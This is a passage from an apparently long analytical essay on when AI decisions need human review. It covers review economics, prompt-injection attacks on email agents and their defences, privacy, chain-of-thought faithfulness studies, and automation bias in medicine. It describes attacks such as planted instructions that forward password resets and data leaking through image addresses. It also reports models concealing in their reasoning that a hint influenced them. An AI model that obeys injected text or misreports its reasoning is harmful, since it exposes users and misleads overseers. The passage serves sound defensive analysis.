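| $10 million | 0.00004% | about 7.5 million |

A bank that makes thousands of small decisions a day could finish 750 audits in a week, but no hospital will perform 7.5 million operations of one rare kind. The model therefore predicts autonomy for frequent, low-stakes decisions and lasting supervision for rare, high-stakes ones. These audit counts assume that auditors catch every error. Auditors who caught only half, like the reviewers in the example, would need about twice as many audits.

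*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) contains a similar rule, but describes reviewers by the error rate that remains after review. The difference matters when a system is very accurate. If reviewers leave an error rate of 0.3%, partly because they introduce mistakes of their own, then reviewing a system with an error rate of 0.2% makes the results worse, even if the review is free.

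The burden of a review also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay to every other task waiting for the same reviewer, so a busy office has reason to stop checking sooner than a quiet one. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), this burden may limit AI in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. A reviewer can quickly check a number the AI copied from a form against the form itself, but checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it.

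The argument from complexity overlooks that opacity makes review less worthwhile. When a system can't show its reasons, reviewers take longer and catch fewer errors. If this doubles r to $4 and halves c to 0.25, the break-even error rate rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, and an operator who used to review a system with a 1% error rate now saves money by not doing so. The operator can then keep the AI out of the decision or let it decide alone, and the second is the opposite of what Liebhold expected.

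Better AI may not make supervised work more accurate either. In Lijo's model, workers know how often the AI errs and choose how long to check each draft. As the AI improves, they check less, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same. That share falls only once the AI errs so rarely that workers stop checking. In Lijo's example, the share before that point is about 0.85% if a missed error takes ten hours to fix.

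### Where the calculation breaks down

The average loss in an operator's records can leave out rare, very large losses. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 costs $50 million, on top of the ordinary errors. That adds $500 to the expected loss per decision, so reviewing a decision is worth over $250 if reviewers catch half of these errors too. There is a 47% chance that 75,000 decisions will include no such loss, and an operator who relied on that record would see no reason to pay for review. A company that such a loss would bankrupt also has reason to spend more than the expected loss to avoid it.

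A thousand copies of one model may all misread a new form on the same morning, whereas a thousand clerks mostly make different mistakes on different days. Even if the average loss per decision is the same, the company using the copies has to find and undo all its errors at once, and audits done before the new form arrived won't have revealed the problem. An attacker who finds the weakness can also trigger it on purpose, which makes the past error rate a poor guide to future errors.

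Sometimes nobody can say what the error rate is. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI systems that write up medical consultations, the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed. A hospital would have to decide what counts as an error before it could use the formula. A wrong estimate can also let errors through. Lijo told an AI reviewer that another AI's drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did. The reviewer then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the documents, compared with none when it had the true rate.

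The formula also applies only if the operator bears the full loss from errors. If $900 of each $1,000 loss falls on customers or strangers, review at a 1% error rate is worth $5 to everyone together but only 50 cents to the operator, who will drop it. The operator's break-even error rate rises tenfold, to 4%. Who bears the loss depends largely on the law. Where others bear it, autonomy can spread well before the system is reliable, contrary to both Liebhold's prediction and the provisional reading.

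### The moral case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that people should always keep some control. Whether operators will drop supervision is a separate question. The paper reserves the term "fully autonomous" for agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. An agent that pays invoices unattended through a fixed payment tool would not count, although it makes autonomous decisions.

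The paper examines how handing over more control to AI agents affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grow because a more independent agent can take on more tasks, but risks to safety, privacy and security grow too. Developers of less autonomous agents decide which code can run and can, for instance, block communication with third parties, but an agent that writes its own code may communicate with them in a way nobody foresaw. Mitchell, Ghosh and their co-authors find many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, and prefer systems that leave people some control.

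They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case shows that a human check can be very valuable when the loss would be catastrophic, but not how often such checks succeed. Those people also had independent evidence to compare, which a clerk approving an agent's payments may not have.

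The most serious reply is that human control may be worth little in practice. Mitchell and Ghosh themselves lend it some support. In a later paper with Passi, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve one request after another stop paying attention and lose the skills needed to notice a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends human involvement where errors could do serious harm, but warns that this is often impractical and that human error can add to the risk. If a tested system would do less harm alone than with a tired reviewer, requiring the reviewer will hurt people. How well reviewers perform is a question for experiments.

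This reply works against compulsory approval, but much less well against other limits, such as a cap on payments, which doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert. The safety report also recommends sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can affect, for example by preventing it from posting to the internet. Safin and Balta consider high autonomy workable for an agent that can only read, such as one that scans new laws and posts summaries for staff. They see the highest barriers for agents that make binding changes to official records without approval. One can therefore oppose requiring human approval for every action and still want the agent in a managed setting.

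Mitchell and colleagues still support human oversight, but they want developers to build in pauses that make users think, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and help them maintain their skills. In the review model, these measures raise the share of errors caught but also the cost of each review. They may be worthwhile for an operator who pays for the errors, but an operator has no financial reason to adopt them if other people bear that cost.

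## Theory: attackers and personal data

The review formula multiplies an error rate by a loss, which assumes that errors happen by accident at a steady rate. But someone who profits from an error will try to make it happen more often. Suppose an email assistant mishandles one message in 10,000 because only a rare phrasing confuses it. The owner of an ordinary inbox might not notice the fault for years. An attacker who has found that phrasing can put it in every message they send, and the assistant may fail on nearly all of them.

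An average error rate depends on how often each kind of case occurs, and an attacker changes those frequencies. Testing on ordinary cases therefore gives little protection against attacks. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, an operator who saw no errors in 3,000 ordinary messages could be 95% confident that the error rate on ordinary mail is below 0.1%, but would learn almost nothing about the error rate on mail written to cause errors.

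### How prompt injection works

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Suppose Ann asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The software joins the developer's instructions, Ann's request and the text of every email into one sequence and passes it to the model. In one of the emails, a stranger has written a line asking any AI that reads it to finish with a fact about penguins. The assistant may then follow the stranger's instruction and add a harmless penguin fact to the end of Ann's summary.

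Nothing in the sequence forces the model to handle the stranger's line differently from Ann's request. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore instructions between them, which makes the attack less likely to work but still possible. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a more harmful version of the example, in which an attacker emails the assistant instructions to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them.

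An older kind of attack, SQL injection, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database can never run the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish data from instructions. David C advises organisations to limit the damage an attack can do, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

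### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
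| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The top row is for a filter that stops 95% of attacks. Willison says that sellers of such filters often advertise figures like this, but that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can offset a tenfold improvement in the defence by sending ten times as many emails, which costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. Resending a failed message may achieve little, since the model will probably respond in much the same way. But attackers learn from failures, and they can use their own account with the same product to practise until they find a message that works, then send it to all the other customers.

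An operator can also reduce k. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a tool can reveal them early. If the operator in the example blocks an attacker after five failures, the chance of success falls from 63% to about 5%. This works only for attempts the operator can see, so it helps little against someone who has practised elsewhere.

### Rules that take something away

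If some attacks will always get through, the operator can limit what a successful one achieves. Willison's rule is never to combine three abilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. A thief needs all three, because the untrusted content carries the instruction, the private data is what the thief wants, and the outward communication delivers it. Ways to communicate outward can be hard to spot. For example, an assistant that can load pictures from the web could request one from the attacker's site and include Ann's private data in the address.

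Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such weaknesses, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. This is some evidence for the causal reading of the forecast, since the companies tightened limits after security problems came to light. But they had released the products without those limits.

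Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it can process untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that deletes files without communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the rule requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant.

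| What the developer removes | How the assistant then works | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with messages from strangers |
| Private data | Runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Almost everything personal about the service |
| Free communication | Writes to trusted recipients, or to others once a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to new contacts |

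A human secretary normally reads strangers' letters, knows the employer's diary and sends routine replies without asking. Every version in the table is clearly more restricted than a person in the same job, so it is in a managed setting. Meta intends the rule to last only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, which fits the provisional reading better than the permanent one.

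The rule doesn't always require prior approval. Meta describes a coding agent that is allowed to change a company's live systems with as little human intervention as possible because, for security, it reads only material from approved authors. This is very close to the kind of autonomy Liebhold predicted.

David C relays a related rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A company wouldn't let a random member of the public issue refunds, so an agent reading mail from the public shouldn't be able to issue them either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns businesses that a valid login gives an agent access to a system but doesn't determine which actions it may take there.

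Operators may not follow these rules when doing so is too inconvenient. Meta concedes that some of the most wanted uses will be hard to fit within the rules, such as an agent that works in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. In 2026 Willison reported that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default for its programming agent Claude Code on several paid plans. In this mode, the agent asks for approval less often. People also connect tools from different suppliers to their own agents, and Willison says that no supplier can protect them from the resulting combination. Ann may combine all three abilities without knowing there is a rule against it.

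### Planning before reading

Another approach lets an agent handle untrusted text but stops the text from steering it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In the most restrictive, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so an attacker can at most make it pick the wrong action. A customer service agent, for example, might be able to send only a link to the customer's last order or to the password page.

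In a looser design, the model settles its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If Ann asks the model to email today's schedule to her boss, it commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before opening the calendar. A malicious calendar entry then can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says, so Ann's boss might receive a false schedule.

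Willison proposed a stricter separation with two models. One plans and uses tools but never sees the untrusted text, and the other reads the text but has no tools. If the task is to write to an address mentioned in an email, the reading model finds the address and stores it under a label. The planning model addresses the message to that label, and ordinary software fills in the actual address. An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the reading model, which has no tools to carry it out.

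This works well when the plan doesn't depend on the text, but it often does. If Ann says "do what the plumber asks in his email", the planning model can't plan without the email's contents. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) criticises an earlier design for keeping untrusted text out of the plan even when the user wants a decision based on it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) calls it rigid to build the two-model split permanently into an agent. According to *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), the safe designs for database access restrict an agent to queries written in advance, so developers have to predict all the data future tasks will need.

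Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this limitation. They intend their designs to stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, and they think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. If they are right, agents built on such models can be secure only if they are confined.

But confinement can also reduce the need for supervision. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the model derives from untrusted data is also untrusted. If a summary draws on one file that Ann, Bob and Carla may read and another that Bob, Carla and Dev may read, only Bob and Carla may receive it. The software checks the labels before each action and asks a person only when the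 action would break the rules.

Earlier studies found that such checks cut the share of tasks an agent completes by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Kolluri and colleagues consider the comparison unfair, because an agent without the checks needs a person to approve every consequential action to be equally safe. They therefore counted the tasks agents could finish without human help. With the same OpenAI model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24% of the tasks alone. One that checked labels finished 36%, and their own design, which also considers the rules while planning, finished 59%.

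The new design saves people time partly by changing what they are asked to approve. Suppose an email lists ten jobs for the agent. Normally, reading it would make the agent's whole session untrusted, and a person would have to approve each job separately. In the new design, the person can approve the email once, and the agent then does the jobs alone. The risk moves to that one approval, because a person who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email also approves it.

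These results suggest that security measures can allow more autonomy, because an operator who confines the flow of data can drop many approvals. But the labels protect only against outsiders. Kolluri and colleagues say the labels do nothing about an agent that misunderstands the task or makes something up, so an operator may still want a person to check the agent's work.

### Why private statistics can't give personal advice

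Private data makes an assistant both useful and worth attacking. Differential privacy defines privacy exactly, and so shows how deep Liebhold's tension between personalisation and privacy is.

Let M be a system whose output is partly random, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

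Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, e is the constant 2.718..., and ε (epsilon) is a number the designer chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing all of one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.105. A health agency can publish the number of flu cases in a city this way by adding a little random noise, because one patient hardly affects the total.

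Personal advice is different. Suppose a system should recommend drug A to patients with a certain allergy and drug B to everyone else, and is right with the same probability q for both groups. It then recommends A to a patient with probability q if the patient has the allergy, and with probability 1 − q if not. The definition requires that q ≤ 1.105 × (1 − q), so q can be at most 52.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

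To be right 99% of the time, the system needs an ε of at least 4.6, since e^4.6 is about 99. One fact about a patient can then make a recommendation 99 times as likely, so anyone who sees the recommendation can make a very good guess about the allergy. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because advice that suits one person has to change when the facts about that person change, and differential privacy with a small ε keeps the advice from changing much.

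The privacy guarantee also weakens as an agent keeps acting from day to day, because under the simplest rule the values of ε for successive outputs add up. A hundred decisions at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 10, and since e^10 is about 22,000, the guarantee is then too weak to mean much.

### Ways round the conflict

Joint differential privacy relaxes the definition. The output Ann receives may depend on her own data to any degree, but the outputs everyone else receives, taken together, must barely depend on it. A navigation service could send Ann the best route to a clinic while ensuring that other drivers' routes reveal almost nothing about where she is going. Ann still has to trust the company that runs the service, because it sees her destination.

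This suits a system that advises Ann better than one that acts for her. If an agent books her clinic appointment, the clinic receives an output that depends entirely on her data. But a human secretary who made the booking would reveal just as much, so this disclosure is no reason to confine an AI system more tightly than a person.

If Ann's own device processes her data, no company has to see it. Developers can combine this with differential privacy by training a general model on many people's data with a small ε, then giving it access to Ann's data only on her phone. The model learns little about any individual in training but can still give Ann personal advice. However, a phone can run only a fairly small model.

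Protected hardware offers a way to use larger models. The data goes to a server whose chips seal it off during processing, so that even the server's owner should be unable to read it. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, requests to the company's new assistant, Siri AI, run either on the device or in Private Cloud Compute, a server system of this kind where Apple says the data is neither stored nor accessible to the company.

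These methods control who sees the data. They do not require a person to approve what the agent does, and they do not stop prompt injection. An assistant that runs entirely on Ann's phone can still follow instructions in a malicious email and send her data to a stranger.

### Whittaker's argument about agents and apps

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, thinks that agents threaten privacy in a way these methods don't address. dig.watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) reports her argument that an agent needs deep access across the whole device to book a restaurant and tell the user's friends. The agent needs the calendar to find a date, the credit card to pay, the browser to search, and the contacts and messages to reach the friends.

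Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt them. It also depends on the separation between apps, which normally stops one app from reading another's data. But an agent built into the operating system can read the screen after Signal has decrypted a message, so the encryption no longer keeps the message private, even though it is still sound. Whittaker compares this to breaking the barrier that protects the brain from germs in the blood.

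She made a stronger claim at Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Town Hall* (2026), she said agents send the data to the cloud because no language model is small enough to run on the user's device. Apple's description contradicts this for at least some requests. But the rest of her argument doesn't depend on where the processing happens. Signal can no longer promise that a message stays private, and Ann's friends never agreed to let her agent read what they wrote.

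The journalist Kenneth Cukier, interviewing Whittaker in 2025, replied that Signal could stay closed to agents and people would go on using it themselves. Whittaker wants developers to be able to keep agents out of their apps. When Cukier asked whether she objected to agents as such or to how companies build them, she settled on the latter.

Apple and Signal have since moved closer to Cukier's position. In October 2026 Apple added a setting that lets users stop Siri from reading apps they choose. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In November Signal began blocking the assistants itself by preventing screenshots on iPhones and on Android phones where it can detect an assistant reading the screen. The block is on by default, as Klosowski (2026) notes in *Signal Moves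 to Block AI Agents*. With the block on, an agent can still book Ann's dinner, but she has to tell her friends about it herself.

The separation is still incomplete. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, admits that agents might still find messages in a device's files and that Signal can't yet offer the block on Apple's desktop computers. Any user can also turn the block off, which exposes the other people in the conversation too. She wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to let developers easily opt out of all such access.

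She also rejects protected hardware as a complete answer, because the company that provides it still decides how much privacy people get. Tiwari and Whittaker make the same complaint about operating systems in *AI Agent, AI Spy*. They see operating systems changing from fairly neutral managers of a device into infrastructure that AI companies control. This objection is about who has power over the agent, so a company could meet it by giving up that power without making the agent less autonomous.

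### Who runs the system, and where

If Ann owned a computer powerful enough to run her assistant at home, where nobody else could see what it did, privacy would give her no reason to approve its payments one by one or to cap them. She might still keep it away from messages that friends sent in confidence, and from errands that would reveal her illness to someone who shouldn't know, which are limits a tactful human secretary would also observe.

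Organisations that already hold the data are in a similar position. A bank knows its customers' incomes and debts, and an AI system that refuses a loan by itself need not read more than a loan officer would. Privacy may affect whether the bank can send those records to an outside AI company, but it has little bearing on whether an employee approves each refusal. Privacy matters most for personal agents that must gather data from many apps and companies.

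Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, sees the problem as one of ownership and access. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*, reports that Marlinspike now runs Confer, an AI chat service whose conversations he says only the user can read, and that he thinks the large AI companies could build one too. If he is right, people will soon not have to choose between a private assistant and a capable one, though a chat service needs far less access than an agent that works across apps.

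Privacy of this kind can even weaken supervision. Marlinspike objects that AI companies score everything users do for signs of misuse and pass the worst cases to human reviewers. A company that can't read its customers' sessions can't do this, nor can it watch an agent at work and interrupt it. He would rather companies monitored the models with narrow AI systems, each looking for one kind of bad behaviour. Unless those checks run inside the private system, only the user can supervise the agent.

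Privacy can still lead to tighter control indirectly, by making decisions worse. An assistant that can't read Ann's Signal messages may book a table for four after one of her friends has cancelled. The more errors it makes, the more worthwhile it is for Ann to check each booking, for the reasons in the review model. She can also eliminate these errors by changing a setting to let the assistant read the messages.

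## Experiments on explanations and human review

Ann can check a booking by reading the reasons her assistant gives or by comparing the booking with what she knows. A bank employee who has to approve a loan refusal and a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system have the same two options, and researchers have tested both. Liebhold expected autonomy to succeed where highly skilled staff were in charge, which assumes that staff can tell good decisions from bad ones. If the stated reasons are often not the real ones, and reviewers miss most errors, a supervised system is less safe than it looks.

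### Hints that change a model's answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a model can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached in some other way. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one answer. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of the reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

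Those figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, most of them newer. Young used 498 questions, and the hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not reliably higher for larger models.

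Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, he used another AI model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, he ran a keyword search that counted any mention of the hint, then used a panel of three models for only the unclear cases.

| What the hint tells the model | Reasoning relied on the hint, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
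|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but it often presented the answer as if the professor's opinion had not influenced it. The lowest rate in the judge's column is for an earlier decision. This is a problem for banks and public offices because their case files contain many earlier decisions.

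A reviewer who sees only the final answer learns much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in 87.5% of their private reasoning but in 28.6% of their answers to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version and 39% in Anthropic's, probably because Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion was broader and the model may have changed in between. A bank therefore can't apply a published rate to its own loan files. Training can also lower the rate. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting a hint during training, the models' reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

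Suppose an irrelevant note in the file changes 300 of a bank's 1,000 loan decisions, and the AI's stated reasons include the note in 70% of those cases. The bank can then identify 210 of the affected decisions. The other 90 are among the 790 decisions whose stated reasons omit the note, so about one in nine of those 790 still depended on it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to an argument that does produce the answer. The paper's experiments used three small models. Even if the objection is right, a refused applicant would still want to know that the professor's opinion influenced the decision. Young also reports a more practical defence by Baker and colleagues, that incomplete reasoning can still help people notice dangerous behaviour. An operator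 can act on a warning sign in the text, but the absence of one does not prove that nothing is wrong.

### What individual neurons do

Other researchers study the inside of the model instead of its written reasoning. A language model contains a very large number of neurons, small units that each compute one number and pass it on. For years, most researchers thought neurons were nearly impossible to interpret because a single neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

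In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative signals are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The estimate depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

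*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion by Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire, has firmer measurements. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in one model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by studying what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron became active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

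Knowing what a model's parts do is far from knowing why a bank's system refused one applicant. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a refusal may depend on dozens of facts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 for each token. At that rate, a 200-token decision letter involves about 57 million neuron signals. Most of them probably concern grammar and wording, but someone would have to find the ones that affected the decision.

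The findings may be useful sooner for inspecting a whole system. An auditor could look for neurons that represent an applicant's nationality, switch them off, and see whether the decisions change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models. But neurons were usually worse at spotting harmful text than classifiers trained to do it.

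Anthropic researchers have also developed a method that is directly relevant to unmentioned hints. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. They can change one of these internal representations and see whether the answer changes. This gives better evidence of what caused the answer than the model's own account, but someone still has to choose which concepts to test. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof about feature attribution doesn't rule out such methods, because it concerns people who see only the attribution.

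### People and AI together

A reviewer who can't rely on the stated reasons may still recognise a wrong answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. This loss appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, while the combination did better in tasks that involved creating content.

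The marketing website Martech Zone reports an average effect of −0.23 and misreads it as meaning that combinations of people and AI do worse than "either working alone". The figure means that the average combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the better of the two, which is a modest loss. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI system 90% and the two together 85%, the AI has helped the person a great deal, but the combination still counts as a loss because the AI would have done better alone.

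According to MIT Sloan, the authors' business school, combinations of people and AI are most promising where people outperform the AI. This weakens the case for human supervision as a lasting arrangement, because reviewers tend to make results worse once the AI outperforms them. The main weakness of this evidence is that all the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's.

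Later trials in medicine used language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Some had GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only the usual sources. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases, and the write-ups already contained the relevant information, which a doctor with a real patient would have to gather and select.

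Doctors did better with AI in the next trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which GPT-4 improved doctors' scores on patient care, although they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But neither trial showed that doctors with AI did better than AI alone, which is the comparison a hospital needs when deciding whether to keep requiring a doctor's approval.

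### When the advice is wrong

Average scores can obscure how often supervisors catch errors, which is their main job. In an earlier experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

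The problem is probably smaller in practice than in the experiment. The researchers invented the suggestions, made 30% of the later ones wrong, and used readings that affected no patient. An older meta-analysis, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a much smaller effect: wrong advice from medical decision software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely.

Reviewers are also more likely to miss what the AI misses. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers and 60 examinations, the readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. Still, it suggests that an operator who sends people only the cases an AI flags should also worry about the unflagged ones.

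Training doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received seriously wrong advice from a language model in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's normal advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

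Explanations don't reliably help people catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. Better explanations might therefore make people more willing to approve AI decisions without making them better at spotting the bad ones.

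Part of the problem is that people can be misled by bad advice from any source. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. A bank that requires two employees to sign a large loan may already have this weakness.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like their real work. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.

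*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics, where some doctors had help from a chatbot that prepared patients' consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so they had apparently not copied its assessments. The trial didn't test whether doctors would have noticed a serious error in them.

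These trials are all medical, and AI decisions about lending may be harder to supervise. A radiologist can look at the scan again and may later learn whether the patient had cancer. A loan officer who approves an AI's decision to refuse a loan will never find out whether the applicant would have repaid, and so has little chance to learn when the AI is wrong.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers could also get worse over time. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics began using AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopies. Sánchez reports that in examinations without the AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covered 1,443 examinations over two three-month periods. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

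Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
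|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' gain while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, six of the 13 found growths less often than at the start, five more often, and two about as often. Some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

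The two results don't necessarily conflict. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who still used AI for other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues measured them after they no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish study is more relevant to a permanent reviewer, who works with AI every day. The Norwegian study matters more to a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors could work without AI again if it had to withdraw it.

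### What approval is worth

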